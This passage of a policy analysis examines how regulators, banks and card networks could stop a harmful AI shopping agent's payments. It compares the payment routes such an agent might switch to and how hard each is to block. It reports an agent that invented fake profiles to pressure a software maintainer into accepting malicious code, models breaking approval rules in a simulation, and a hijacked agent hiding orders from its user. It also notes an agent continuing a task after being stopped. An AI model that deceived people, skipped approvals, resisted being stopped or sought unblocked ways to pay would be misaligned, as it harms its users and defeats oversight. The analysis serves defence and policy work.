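An agent could also use Ana's online banking as if it were Ana. The bank would then have no intermediary to identify and would probably treat the agent's clicks as hers. European rules make this hard for an agent to do unattended. Banks must end an online session after five minutes without activity, and a customer's approval of an online transfer must normally be specific to the amount and the recipient. An agent that tried to pay a new seller should have to wait for Ana to approve the payment. Transfers to people or businesses on her trusted list may go through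 without her approval. American banks have more freedom to decide which transfers need extra proof.

Agents' restrictions vary as much for banking as for shopping. Google says Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it opens sites with highly sensitive financial data. Anthropic's ban on financial transactions covers transfers as well as purchases. OpenClaw's model can use a bank account open in the browser it controls.

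Customers also take a legal risk if they give an agent their banking logins. Ashurst notes that under the EU's payment rules, a customer who wants a refund for an unauthorised payment must have taken all reasonable steps to keep her security credentials safe. Her contract with the bank probably also restricts sharing them. This should discourage careful users from giving an agent their passwords. How the rules apply is less clear if a customer logs in herself and then lets the agent take over. Whether the law treats the resulting payments as authorised is a separate question.

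Acting quickly matters more with transfers than with cards. If a card purchase goes wrong, the issuer can dispute it and often recover the money through the merchant's bank. Once a transfer has arrived, Ana's bank usually has to ask the recipient's bank to return the money, which may already be gone.

### Blocking ordinary cards and accounts in an emergency

Suppose an agent without designated credentials is placing fraudulent orders, and the police or a financial regulator wants its payments stopped within hours. They could have a known user's card blocked, ask the agent's provider for a list of users, or have issuers look for payments that resemble the agent's.

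Blocking one user's card is fairly easy, because a single bad order is enough to trace it to its issuer. EU law lets issuers reserve the right to block a card for security reasons or on suspicion of unauthorised or fraudulent use. That clearly covers a fraudster's card, but less obviously the card of an honest customer whose agent is buying too much with her permission. She would probably ask for the block herself, though.

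Instead of cancelling the card, the issuer could refuse only online payments, since an authorisation request usually shows how the buyer presented the card. Ana could then still buy groceries in a supermarket. The issuer could also allow her existing subscriptions, which shops should label as merchant-initiated, but she couldn't order anything online herself with that card. Freezing her bank account would stop transfers too, but it would be much harsher, because it could also stop her rent payment and lock out anyone who shares the account.

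Even after Ana replaces her card, an agent still signed in at a shop where she had saved the old one might be able to keep buying with the new one. Card networks run services that send the new number to participating shops that had the old one saved, so that customers' subscriptions don't lapse. To stop the agent, the issuer would have to keep the new number out of these updates, or Ana would have to remove the agent's access at each shop.

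Stopping an agent can take more than one step. Google says that if a user clicks "Stop" in the side panel while Gemini Spark, its longer-running agent, is browsing, the agent looks for a way to continue the task, which may include moving to a remote browser. To cancel the task completely, the user has to stop it in Spark's own text box. On a Mac, OpenClaw lets users copy cookies, the small files that keep them signed in to websites, from their own browser into the agent's. After that, disconnecting the agent from the user's browser won't necessarily sign it out of the shops.

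The provider's list of users would cover far more people, but it might not identify their cards. Stripe has payment records for purchases through Link, but if an agent uses cards saved at shops, its provider may have no card details. The authority would then have to send names to many issuers and hope they matched the right customers.

The provider may also know less about its users' purchases in the future. Muse keeps a complete record of its actions, which the user can see and an investigator could find useful. But Meta plans a confidential version, due by the end of 2026, that encrypts the whole virtual computer with a key that only the user holds. Meta would presumably still know who had an account and could probably still shut the service down. But it could not see which users' agents had placed the bad orders, so Stripe's records would become more important.

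Most people on such a list would have done nothing wrong. If 1,000 of the 10 million Americans who downloaded Muse had agents that were placing fraudulent orders, blocking everyone's cards would affect about 10,000 people for each of those 1,000. A provider willing to suspend the agent would also leave little reason to block cards. The list would be more useful for warning users or narrowing down suspects. Software like OpenClaw keeps its settings on the user's own computer, so there may be no complete list of its users.

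Card networks and issuers can look for patterns without the provider's help. A network sees payments from many issuers, so it could notice thousands of cards suddenly paying $60 to the same shop. It could refuse those payments for a few hours, but that would also block ordinary customers. An agent that bought different things from different shops would be much harder to detect. Issuers could look for data-centre IP addresses and missing device signals, but they would have that information only where shops used 3-D Secure. Agents making legitimate purchases also produce the same signs.

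Even a fairly accurate filter would refuse many legitimate payments, because the harmful ones would be rare. As an invented example, suppose that people and agents make 10 million online payments in a day and the harmful agent makes 10,000 of them. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful payments and wrongly refuses 1% of the others would stop 9,000 harmful payments and refuse about 100,000 legitimate ones.

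| | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful agent's payments | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| All other payments | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

Issuers would refuse about 11 legitimate payments for every harmful one. To bring this down to roughly one for one, they would have to cut the error rate to about 0.1%. Honest agents would probably have more than their share of payments wrongly refused, because their payments look most like the ones the filter is meant to catch.

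Issuers could reduce the damage by asking the cardholder to approve a payment instead of refusing it. In Europe, an issuer can already reject a payment sent without authentication, so that the shop tries again with 3-D Secure. Most honest customers would lose only a few seconds, and a faulty agent would stop if its user noticed the request and declined. American shops that don't use 3-D Secure would lose the sale. A criminal using their own card would approve the payment, so the issuer would still have to identify them and block the card.

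## Prepaid cards, stablecoins and newly opened accounts

When an issuer blocks Ana's card, it has already identified her. But an agent's operator, the person or company running it, could get a new payment method. Whether anyone then checks the operator's identity depends on the type of payment method and often on the amount.

### Prepaid cards

A prepaid card holds money loaded onto it in advance. An open-loop card carries a payment network's logo and works at most shops that accept that network. A closed-loop card, such as a shop's gift card, works only at that shop or a limited group of shops. Regulators consider low-value prepaid cards fairly low-risk and let people buy some of them without proving who they are.

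The American thresholds appear in *Final Rule* (2011), guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering. The rule exempts an open-loop card from customer checks if its value never exceeds $1,000 on any day and it cannot be used abroad, send money to other cardholders or accept reloads from outside the banking system, such as cash at a shop.

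For closed-loop cards the threshold is $2,000, and the card may work abroad. The threshold applies to the total value on the card over the day. In FinCEN's example, a customer starts the day with $1,500, spends $1,000 and adds $600. The balance never exceeds $1,500, but the day's total is $2,100, which is over the threshold.

The closed-loop threshold applies to each card, not each buyer. To address large purchases, FinCEN requires a shop that sells anyone more than $10,000 worth of prepaid cards in a day to collect customer information and report suspicious activity, unless the shop has policies reasonably designed to prevent such sales.

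Banks issue many open-loop cards and have their own identity rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) explains that American regulators expect a bank to treat the holder of a reloadable card as its customer, and so check the holder's identity. If the card can't be reloaded and offers no credit or overdraft, the bank's customer is generally the programme manager, the company that runs the card scheme, so the bank may not know who is using the card.

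The EU is much stricter. Its anti-money-laundering directive, in the chapter *Customer Due Diligence*, lets member states waive some checks on cards that hold no more than €150. The card must also be either non-reloadable or both limited to €150 a month and usable only in that country. The waiver doesn't cover online payments above €50, so anonymous cards can't be used for them. Merchants' banks may accept anonymous cards from outside the EU only if those cards meet equivalent conditions, and a member state can refuse anonymous cards altogether.

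The European Union's *Application of customer due diligence measures* (2024), which applies from July 2027, narrows this further. It lets supervisors exempt only non-reloadable cards that hold up to €150 and are used to buy goods or services from the issuer or a network of providers. The card must not be linked to a payment account, and its holder must not be able to exchange the money for cash or, with narrow exceptions, crypto-assets. If "network" means a limited group of shops, as seems likely, anonymous cards that work almost anywhere will disappear from the EU and ordinary gift cards will remain.

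An issuer can block an anonymous card as easily as Ana's. But the issuer may not know who holds it, in which case it can't look up that person's other cards or identify them to the police.

Designation doesn't necessarily solve this. Visa accepts eligible prepaid cards for its agent tokens, so an agent could in principle have a designated credential backed by a card that nobody has linked to a person. Visa could still cancel the token, but the issuer might have no name to verify when someone enrolled the card. Issuers might therefore exclude such cards from the programme, and they probably should if they want to be able to trace the token to a person.

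### New bank accounts

A bank account lets an agent spend far more than a gift card does, but software can't open one in its own right. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that an agent in traditional finance must go through account opening, identity checks and screening for money laundering before it can transact. Any account an agent uses therefore always belongs to somebody else, at least on paper.

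When a person applies from home, the bank typically asks for a photo of their passport and a selfie, and software compares the two faces. A liveness check looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, not a picture or a recording. The bank may also read the passport's chip or look the document up in the issuing authority's records. These extra checks can help catch a convincing fake image of a passport, which has no chip and no entry in a government database.

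For a business account, the bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, according to the European Parliament's summary of the new EU regulation. This goes further than the tax ID in Visa's onboarding form and should make shell companies less useful, though it works less well if the named owner is standing in for someone else.

Some firms now offer accounts for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from Ant International, a payments company, that agents can use to move money under set permissions. Such an account is close to a designated credential, because the firm knows that agents are using it and can presumably withdraw their access without closing the account. By contrast, Daodu's *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase has prohibited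 outside agents from accessing customers' accounts.

Banks that allow agents may still have to check who is controlling an account. The new EU regulation requires a firm to carry out checks when it doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone authorised to act for the customer. The wording seems aimed at human impostors, but a bank that noticed software operating a new account could reasonably have the same doubt, and the rule would give it grounds to contact the customer.

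### How well identity checks hold

American financial firms must report suspicious activity to FinCEN. FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the reports filed in 2021, or 42% of the total, related to identity and covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. According to the ABA Banking Journal, attackers impersonated someone else to defraud victims in 69% of the identity-related reports, used compromised credentials to get into real customers' accounts in 18%, and exploited insufficient verification in 13%.

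Of these figures, the 13% comes closest to measuring failed identity checks, and it equals roughly 5% of all reports that year. It isn't a failure rate, because the reports record suspicions, not proven crimes, and banks can't report false customers they never noticed. The reports also cover existing accounts and individual transactions as well as new accounts. The figures show that false identities were already a very large problem before people had AI shopping agents.

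They also predate good AI image generators, which have made pictures of documents much easier to fake. AI or Not (2026), which sells software for detecting AI-generated content, asked 16 image models for passports, driving licences and national identity cards, and got them in 92% of 75 attempts, according to Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*. The company acknowledges that its audit did not include chip reads, database lookups or liveness checks, so the result does not show how often a bank would open an account using these pictures.

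Vinogradov (2025) was more sceptical, finding in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that the open-source image models tested could imitate a document's surface appearance but consistently failed to reproduce its structural and forensic features. Image models have improved since, so that result may not last. Even so, both studies suggest that a bank takes a much bigger risk if it relies on a photograph alone than if it also consults an independent record.

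None of these checks helps much when a real person opens an account and then lends or sells it. The passport is genuine, and the selfie and government records match it, but someone else is using the account. FinCEN's breakdown doesn't count these accounts separately, so it doesn't show how common they are. A bank has to detect them from later activity, for example when a student's account starts paying for advertising in four countries.

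A lent account is still more useful to investigators than one opened under a false identity, because it leads to a real person who may know who asked for the account and how they paid for it.

### Tests of AI systems acting alone

A person could obtain any of these instruments and hand it to an agent. The best-known test of whether an agent could obtain one without that help is RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. Its 20 evaluations cover skills that an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, including buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks needed to access financial services.

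AISI tracked models' progress on 11 of these evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep running there.

The 60% covers a mixture of skills, so it isn't a pass rate for bank checks. AISI also simplified the tasks and warned that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting. But the models it tested are well over a year old and today's are much more capable, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what agents can't do now.

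A newer test, *Business Arena* (2026), places agents in a simulated marketplace as sellers and fines them for trading without the required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no penalised violations, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash incurred almost none. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650 in fines, and MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750.

These approvals aren't identity checks, and a model that follows the rules in a simulation might not follow them elsewhere. But the differences between models matter for payments because DeepSeek and MiniMax both release models that people can download and run themselves, where no provider can step in. If agents using those models are also the most likely to skip a required approval, a rule that relies on agents' good behaviour will work worst for the agents that are hardest to control from outside.

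There is less evidence about agents that handle real money than their marketing suggests. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed ten cryptocurrency projects that advertised investment agents and found that most did not trade autonomously. Five only gave advice or simulated trades. Four projects were relatively transparent and had public blockchain addresses, but even for these the researchers couldn't confirm whether the agent was acting alone or a person was signing the transactions. A payment from an "agent's wallet" may therefore have been made by a person.

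Agents have also invented identities without anyone telling them to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent in a cybersecurity test that created fake online profiles to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. The report describes no bank or payment, and an online profile is much easier to create than a bank account. Still, the incident makes it harder to assume that an agent would stop at an identity check just because nobody had told it to lie.

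### Paying with a stablecoin

An agent with no bank account can still hold cryptocurrency. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers agents that would earn their own income and pay for their own computing. It argues that they would depend on cryptocurrency because they have no natural person's identity to show a bank. They would also depend on suppliers of AI models and cloud computing that accept it. Gong notes that software can already control addresses on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, without opening an account with anyone.

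The most practical cryptocurrency for payments is a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A company issues the tokens and holds reserves to back them. The tokens are held at an address on a blockchain, and anyone with that address's private key, a long secret number, can move them. A wallet is the software or service that manages the key.

x402 is a standard for making such payments over the web. Its name comes from 402, the code that web servers have long reserved for "payment required". Suppose Ana's agent wants to know whether $60 is a good price for the kettle, and a data service sells the price history for 10 cents. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describe the steps, which would go roughly as follows:

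1. The agent asks the service for the price history.
2. The service replies with its payment terms: which token it accepts, how much it wants and which address to pay.
3. If the price is within the agent's limits, the agent's wallet signs an authorisation for 10 cents to that address.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain side of the payment, submits it and may cover the transaction fee.
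6. When the payment appears on the blockchain, the service sends the price history.

In other versions, the agent submits the payment itself, without a facilitator. Some systems add up many small payments and later record only the total on the blockchain.

Nobody in this exchange has to know who Ana is. A card issuer knows whose account it is charging, but the signature here shows only that the payer has the key. The service gets paid whether or not it knows who she is, so it has little commercial reason to ask for identification.

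Zhang and colleagues explain that developers want this because card networks authorise each purchase separately. That works better for a $60 kettle than for hundreds of 10-cent requests. They also warn that a payment can go through without the buyer getting the service. Ana would then have no issuer to ask for a refund, though she might not mind losing 10 cents.

The wallet can limit what the agent spends. Zhang and colleagues describe wallets that check each payment against the owner's rules, such as a cap on total spending, before releasing it. The owner can also give the agent an allowance instead of the whole balance. Both measures protect Ana from a faulty agent, much as a token's limits do, but a criminal who owns the wallet can set the rules as loosely as they like.

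Agents already make many stablecoin payments. Daodu mentions 13 million agent payments on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain associated with the company Ripple. The count is a poor guide to value, since a single agent can make thousands of tiny payments. Most shops that sell kettles don't take stablecoins, so for now stablecoins matter more for buying data, software and computing power than for buying physical goods.

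A separate standard could reintroduce identity checks. Daodu describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, which lets a website require an agent to show whom it represents before the website approves a transaction. The agent's user would already have proved their identity with a government document and a biometric signature. The protocol would only affect websites that chose to ask for this proof.

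### Who can freeze a stablecoin

The company that issues a stablecoin usually has the most power over it. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can each block an address so that even someone with its key can't move the tokens there. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US stablecoin law, requires the issuers it covers to have the technical ability to carry out lawful orders to block tokens in this way.

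A stablecoin issuer can block an address with a single instruction that takes effect within minutes, but getting to that point may take far longer. The issuer needs to know which address to block, and it will often want a court order or a police request first, because a mistaken freeze could cut off someone's savings. The freeze also covers only the tokens still at the address, and any money the agent spent in the meantime belongs to the sellers.

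A cryptocurrency exchange, like a bank, can freeze the balance in a customer's account without waiting for the issuer. So can a company that runs a hosted wallet, where the company holds the key and moves tokens on the customer's instructions. Neither can freeze tokens at an address it doesn't control.

These companies usually know their customers as well. Under the new EU regulation, crypto firms must carry out full checks on one-off transactions of €1,000 or more, and below that amount they must still identify customers and verify their identities. Crypto firms have no real equivalent of the exemption for small prepaid cards.

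The owner of a self-hosted wallet keeps its key, perhaps on the same computer as the agent. No company has to approve the wallet's payments, and none has checked who owns it. The developer of the wallet software normally can't freeze the tokens. The facilitator in an x402 payment can decline to submit a particular transaction, and the seller can refuse to deliver, but the agent can still spend the tokens elsewhere. The issuer is therefore the only company that can stop the tokens from moving. If the wallet holds a cryptocurrency with no issuer, such as bitcoin, nobody without the key can stop it from moving.

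The issuer of a dollar stablecoin can usually freeze it, and the public ledger lets investigators follow payments from an address in a way they can't with a card. But they may not be able to link that address to a name until the money reaches an exchange or a seller that has identified its customer.

### When a person pays for the agent

An agent can also ask a person to pay. This is usually innocent, as when a company's agent prepares an invoice and an employee pays it, or when Ana's agent finds the kettle and she buys it herself. It becomes a problem when a network has blocked a harmful agent and someone keeps buying things for it, either knowingly or because they think the job is legitimate.

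Payment checks are almost useless here because nothing about the payment is false. The issuer sees its customer using their own card on their own phone. If 3-D Secure requires approval, the cardholder gives it. A designated credential wouldn't help either, since the agent takes no part in the payment.

This arrangement has limits, though. A hired payer costs money, works at human speed and can spend only what their own card or account allows. Most people would also want the money in advance, so the agent needs funds that nobody has frozen yet. The payer can also become suspicious, as the software maintainer did in AISI's test, and refuse or call the police.

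The law can also reach people in a way that it can't reach software. Someone who knowingly pays for a fraud risks prosecution, and someone who did it unknowingly can still show investigators the messages and the source of the money. Once the bank identifies that person, it can block their card in minutes, but identifying them probably means starting from what they bought and where it was delivered.

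### The routes compared

The times below are estimates based on how each system works, not published response times. They assume that someone has already noticed the harm.

| Route | Identity check | Spending limit | Who can block it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated credential | The issuer's check on the cardholder; the network also registers the agent's provider | The user's instruction and the card's own limit | The user, provider or network, and probably the issuer | Minutes |
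| A person's own card | The issuer's check when the person applied | The card's credit limit or balance | The user or the issuer | Minutes, once someone identifies the card |
| Transfer from a person's own account | The bank's check when the person applied | The balance and the bank's transfer limits | The bank | Minutes for new transfers; recovering an earlier one is slow and may fail |
| Anonymous prepaid card, US | None required for the holder | $1,000 a day on an open-loop card, $2,000 on a closed-loop one | The card's issuer | Minutes for a known card; much longer to find the holder |
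| Anonymous prepaid card, EU (until July 2027) | None required for the holder | €150 on the card, €50 per online payment | The card's issuer; merchants' banks must refuse some foreign cards | Minutes for a known card; much longer to find the holder |
| New personal account | Document and identity details, often with a selfie and liveness check | Set by the bank | The bank | Minutes for a known account; days or more to find who controls it if the name is false or borrowed |
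| New business account | The company and its beneficial owners | Set by the bank | The bank | Minutes for a known account; days or more to see through a shell company |
| Stablecoin at an exchange or in a hosted wallet | The company's check on its customer | The balance and the company's limits | The exchange or wallet company, or the token's issuer | Minutes if the company acts itself; longer through the issuer |
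| Stablecoin in a self-hosted wallet | None | The balance | The token's issuer | Minutes to carry out; hours to weeks if the issuer wants a legal order |
| Another person pays | That person's bank checked them earlier | That person's own limits | That person's bank or issuer | Minutes once identified; finding them may take days or weeks |

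## How much containment is left when payments can move

An agent that loses its designated credential can use any other payment method it has access to. This shift is usually called displacement. If most harmful spending shifts this way, revoking the credential stops little of it, so the value of requiring designated credentials depends on how much displacement to expect.

### A simple model

Multiplying three numbers gives a rough estimate of the share of harmful spending that revocation stops:

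share stopped = d × r × (1 − s)

Here d is the share of the harmful spending that uses designated credentials. Of that spending, r is the share whose credentials somebody finds and revokes in time. Of the spending blocked this way, s is the share that moves to another payment instrument and goes through anyway.

Suppose a faulty agent would place $1,000 of wrong orders if nobody stopped it, $500 of them with designated tokens, so d is 0.5. The network revokes the tokens in time to block $475 of that $500, so r is 0.95. Another card then pays for $47.50 of the blocked orders, so s is 0.1. Revocation therefore stops $427.50 of the wrong orders, or about 43% of the total.

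The formula leaves out anything issuers achieve by blocking ordinary cards, which they can do with or without a mandate.

### A faulty agent and a deliberate evader

The figures in this table are illustrative guesses, not measurements. The faulty agent is a popular shopping agent with a bug that places extra orders. Its users don't want those orders, so few will give it another card. The evader is a fraudster's agent. The fraudster has little reason to register it and a strong incentive to keep other payment methods ready.

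| | d | r | s | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent, no mandate | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 43% |
| Faulty agent, mandate | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Evader, no mandate | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| Evader, mandate | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1% |

The mandate works well against the faulty agent but barely affects the evader. Even if it somehow put all of the evader's spending on designated credentials, it would stop only 9.5% of that spending with s still at 0.9. An r of 0.95 is also probably too high for the evader, since a network can find a registered provider's tokens much more easily than a fraudster's.

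A mandate's overall effect therefore depends on which kind of agent does most of the harm. If faulty agents accounted for 80% of harmful spending and evaders for 20%, the mandate would raise the share stopped from 34% to 62%. If the proportions were reversed, the share would rise from 9% to 16%. The real proportions are hard to estimate because agents still make so few purchases.

The three numbers also affect each other. If networks often interrupted honest users' shopping by cutting off whole providers, some users would give their agents a spare card, which would raise s. If shops refused undeclared agents, s would fall.

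### An agent that acts against its own user

A third type of harmful agent buys things its user doesn't want and looks for another way to pay when a payment fails. Someone may have hijacked it by hiding instructions on a web page it reads, or its training may have given it a goal its user doesn't share. It is as persistent as the evader, but its user wants it to stop, and she can cancel her cards, change her passwords and call her bank.

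The value of d for this agent should be about the same as for the faulty one, because Ana and the provider chose the credential before anything went wrong. Detection may be worse because the agent could hide its orders from her, although they would still appear on her card statement. So d might be 0.9 under a mandate and r might be 0.8.

The value of s depends mainly on what other ways to pay the agent can reach. If it shops through something like ChatGPT Wallet and has no access to Ana's browser or shop accounts, it has few alternatives, and s might be 0.1. The block would then stop 65% of the harmful spending. If the agent works in a browser where Ana has saved her cards and stayed signed in to her shop accounts, s might be 0.8, and the block would stop only 14%.

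This type therefore falls between the other two, and its position depends largely on people's choices about access. A mandate could influence those choices. If it also barred providers from giving their agents access to ordinary instruments, it would lower s for this type as well as raising d, though the evader's operator would ignore that rule.

More capable agents could depend less on the access their users give them. An agent that could pass a bank's identity checks under a false name could open its own account, and its s would move towards the evader's. But the account would start empty, so the agent would have to transfer Ana's money into it, which her bank might question, or earn its own. Until it could fund the account, cutting off its access to her money would still contain most of its spending.

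### Chip cards in the United States

The history of card payments gives some idea of what values of s are realistic. When American banks began issuing chip cards, counterfeit cards became much harder to use in shops. The chip did not protect online purchases, where the buyer still typed in the card number.

For the Federal Reserve study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) surveyed card networks about fraud in 2015 and 2016, when chip use was growing fast. They counted only completed payments that a third party made without the cardholder's permission. In the table, remote payments are those made without presenting the card in person, mostly online.

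| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip payments, as a share of in-person card spending | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| All card fraud | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| Fraud per $100 of card spending | 13.55 cents | 13.46 cents |

In-person card fraud fell by $770 million, remote card fraud rose by $1.17 billion, and the overall fraud rate hardly changed. Counterfeit card fraud went from the largest type of card fraud to the second largest, while every other type grew.

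Dividing the rise by the fall would give an s of about 1.5, which is impossible, so some of the rise must have had other causes. Card fraud was already growing quickly. In a separate survey of banks, Gerdes and colleagues estimated that criminals made 14.0 million fraudulent payments with credit cards in 2012 and more than twice as many, 30.4 million, three years later. But even if a third of the rise in remote fraud would have happened anyway, the rest would have offset the entire fall in shop fraud.

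Criminals moving online would produce this pattern, though two years of national totals can't show that the same criminals moved, and the study doesn't claim that they did. Moving would have been easy, because a thief with a stolen card number could use it at an online checkout without a new account or much new skill. An agent that has lost its token but still has the user's card number could do the same.

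### Customer authentication in Europe

Europe's identity check on customers, which became a legal requirement for many payments in 2020, went further than the chip because it also covers online purchases. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud figures from banks and payment companies every six months. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers 2022 to 2024, so it can compare payments with and without the check, but not fraud before and after the check became mandatory.

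For card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), fraud per euro spent in 2024 was twice as high without the check as with it. For payments to sellers whose banks were outside the area, it was three times as high. This is reasonable evidence that the check helps, but not proof, because banks don't choose at random which payments to check. Checked bank transfers had more fraud than unchecked ones, which the EBA and ECB think is because banks tend to check the riskier transfers.

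The fraud that remained was concentrated where the check was weak or absent. Fraud per euro on European cards was 17 times as high when the seller's bank was outside the area as on domestic payments. The law may not require the check for those outside sellers. More recent figures from Cyprus fit this pattern. Card fraud there was about 24 times more likely in cross-border payments than in domestic ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). The country's central bank blamed differences in regulation and poor cooperation between payment companies across borders.

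Some of the exceptions within Europe had high fraud rates too. In 2024, fraud made up 0.12% to 0.15% of the value of merchant-initiated payments made without the check, compared with 0.091% for all remote card payments. But the rate was 0.02% to 0.03% for remote payments to sellers on the customer's trusted list, probably in part because the list limits who can receive the money. A mandate would probably need exceptions too, and one for payments to named sellers should attract less abuse than one for any payment under a certain amount.

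Criminals also got around the check by persuading customers to make the payment themselves, for example by posing as their bank. This kind of deception accounted for 65% of the value of bank-transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024, while the total rose by 24% to €2.5 billion. Losses from deception therefore grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, and all other transfer fraud fell slightly. Card fraud grew by only 4%. In Ireland, losses from payment fraud rose by over a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

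The EBA (2025) concluded that authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent, while newer kinds often target exempt payments or trick customers into approving fraudulent ones. So s was probably below 1. Unlike the American chip, the European check covered most of the value of both card payments and bank transfers, which left criminals fewer easy alternatives. But the figures don't allow a good estimate of s, because fraud might have grown faster without the check.

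### The banks behind spam

The best example of a payment block that kept working comes from spam. Around 2010, much of it advertised medicines and pirated software. Independent advertisers sent the messages for a commission, typically 40% of each sale for medicines, and a sponsor ran the shop. To take customers' card payments, the sponsor needed a merchant account with a bank.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers found that three banks handled the payments for sites advertised in over 95% of the spam they examined. Sponsors could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but setting up a new banking relationship could take weeks. The researchers therefore suspected that closing merchant accounts would do much more damage than closing websites.

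Brand owners soon began to use the card networks to try to cut off payments to sellers of pirated goods. A software company, for instance, would order a pirated copy of its own product, trace the merchant account that took the payment and complain to the card network. The network then told the merchant's bank to act or face fines.

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 sponsors, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. Their card issuers told them which bank had collected each payment. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. Whenever a merchant account dropped out of use, they looked at what happened to their next order from the same sponsor.

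| Next order from the same sponsor | Account without a complaint | Account with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

A complaint usually made the sponsor switch banks, but sponsors that received one were hardly more likely to stop taking orders. A later order went through in 38 of 48 cases, so s was about 0.8. On these numbers alone, the brand owners' campaign would look like another case of displacement.

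Complaints worked much better against software sellers. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every sponsor that sold pirated copies of its products, and it pursued each new account they opened. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 had no further successful orders, compared with 4 of the 32 for medicines. Those numbers are small, but one sponsor told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Within weeks, a member of an underground forum wrote that all the software sponsors had closed. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2012) that the software company had virtually shut down the market overnight.

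Two software sponsors survived by removing that company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other companies' software. Only the brand owner could file a complaint about pirated copies of its software.

Medicine sellers adapted more successfully. Some switched from branded drugs to generics, and others described themselves to the card networks as a different kind of business. Nearly 90% of the medicine payments carried the right business code at the start of the study, but only about 30% did by the last two months.

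Brand owners also seem to have lost some of the advantage they had gained. By 2016, as they stepped up their complaints, shops selling counterfeit goods had come to rely on specialised "bullet-proof" card processors, according to a talk listed by USENIX (2016), a computing association.

### Why that block held

Merchant accounts were scarce, and losing one was expensive. Banks that accepted these risky sponsors commonly withheld 10% of each sponsor's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A sponsor that lost its account would probably also lose the withheld money, which in many cases was more than $1 million.

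Sponsors also had few other ways to get paid. An earlier study of a large online pharmacy found that over 95% of its revenue came through card networks. Some software sponsors tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. A shop can't make its customers use a form of payment just by accepting it. A bank that took on one of these sponsors could also expect trouble, because the software company acted on each new account.

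| | What became harder | What stayed open | Cost of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip cards | Using counterfeit cards in shops | Online purchases with a card number | Very low | In-person fraud fell; remote fraud rose by more |
| European authentication | Using stolen card details or passwords | Exempt payments, sellers outside Europe, deceiving the customer | Moderate | Less fraud on checked card payments; more deception in transfers |
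| Complaints about medicine sellers | Keeping a merchant account | Other banks, often under a false business code | High | Most sellers moved and continued |
| Complaints about software sellers | Keeping any merchant account | Very little for most sellers | Very high | Most of the market closed, at least for a time |

A harmful shopping agent differs from these sponsors in that it spends money rather than collecting it. The software company only had to stop a few dozen shops from receiving card payments, but a network trying to stop an agent from spending faces millions of cards and accounts, most of which any shop will accept.

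The study contains a small example of how hard it is to block a buyer. Some sponsors noticed the researchers' test orders and began refusing cards from particular issuers. This caused delay and trouble, but the researchers found other issuers willing to work with them and continued. A criminal with stolen cards would have fewer constraints than this handful of academics, who had to satisfy an ethics review.

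It may still be possible to block some of what an agent does with its money. If it needs something that only a few companies sell, such as a very large amount of computing power, those companies can refuse to sell to it, whatever card it uses. And if a fraudster's agent sells fake goods, it needs an account to receive its victims' payments, as the spam sponsors did. Pressure on sellers and receiving accounts will probably do more against evaders than a rule about which credentials agents pay with.

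### What delay is worth

Supporters of revocation can reply that even a temporary block can be useful. In an emergency, a few hours could be enough for a provider to fix a bug, a cloud company to shut down a fraudster's servers, or the police to warn sellers.

The formula can account for this if s reflects time. Suppose an evader needs one day to replace a blocked instrument, and the authorities need nine days to find and block the new one. The agent can then pay on nine days out of every ten. If it spends at a steady rate and doesn't make up for the missed days later, s is 0.9 and the repeated blocks stop 10% of its spending. The table gives other invented cases.

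| Time to replace an instrument | Time to find and block the new one | Spending stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 days | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 9 days | 10% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
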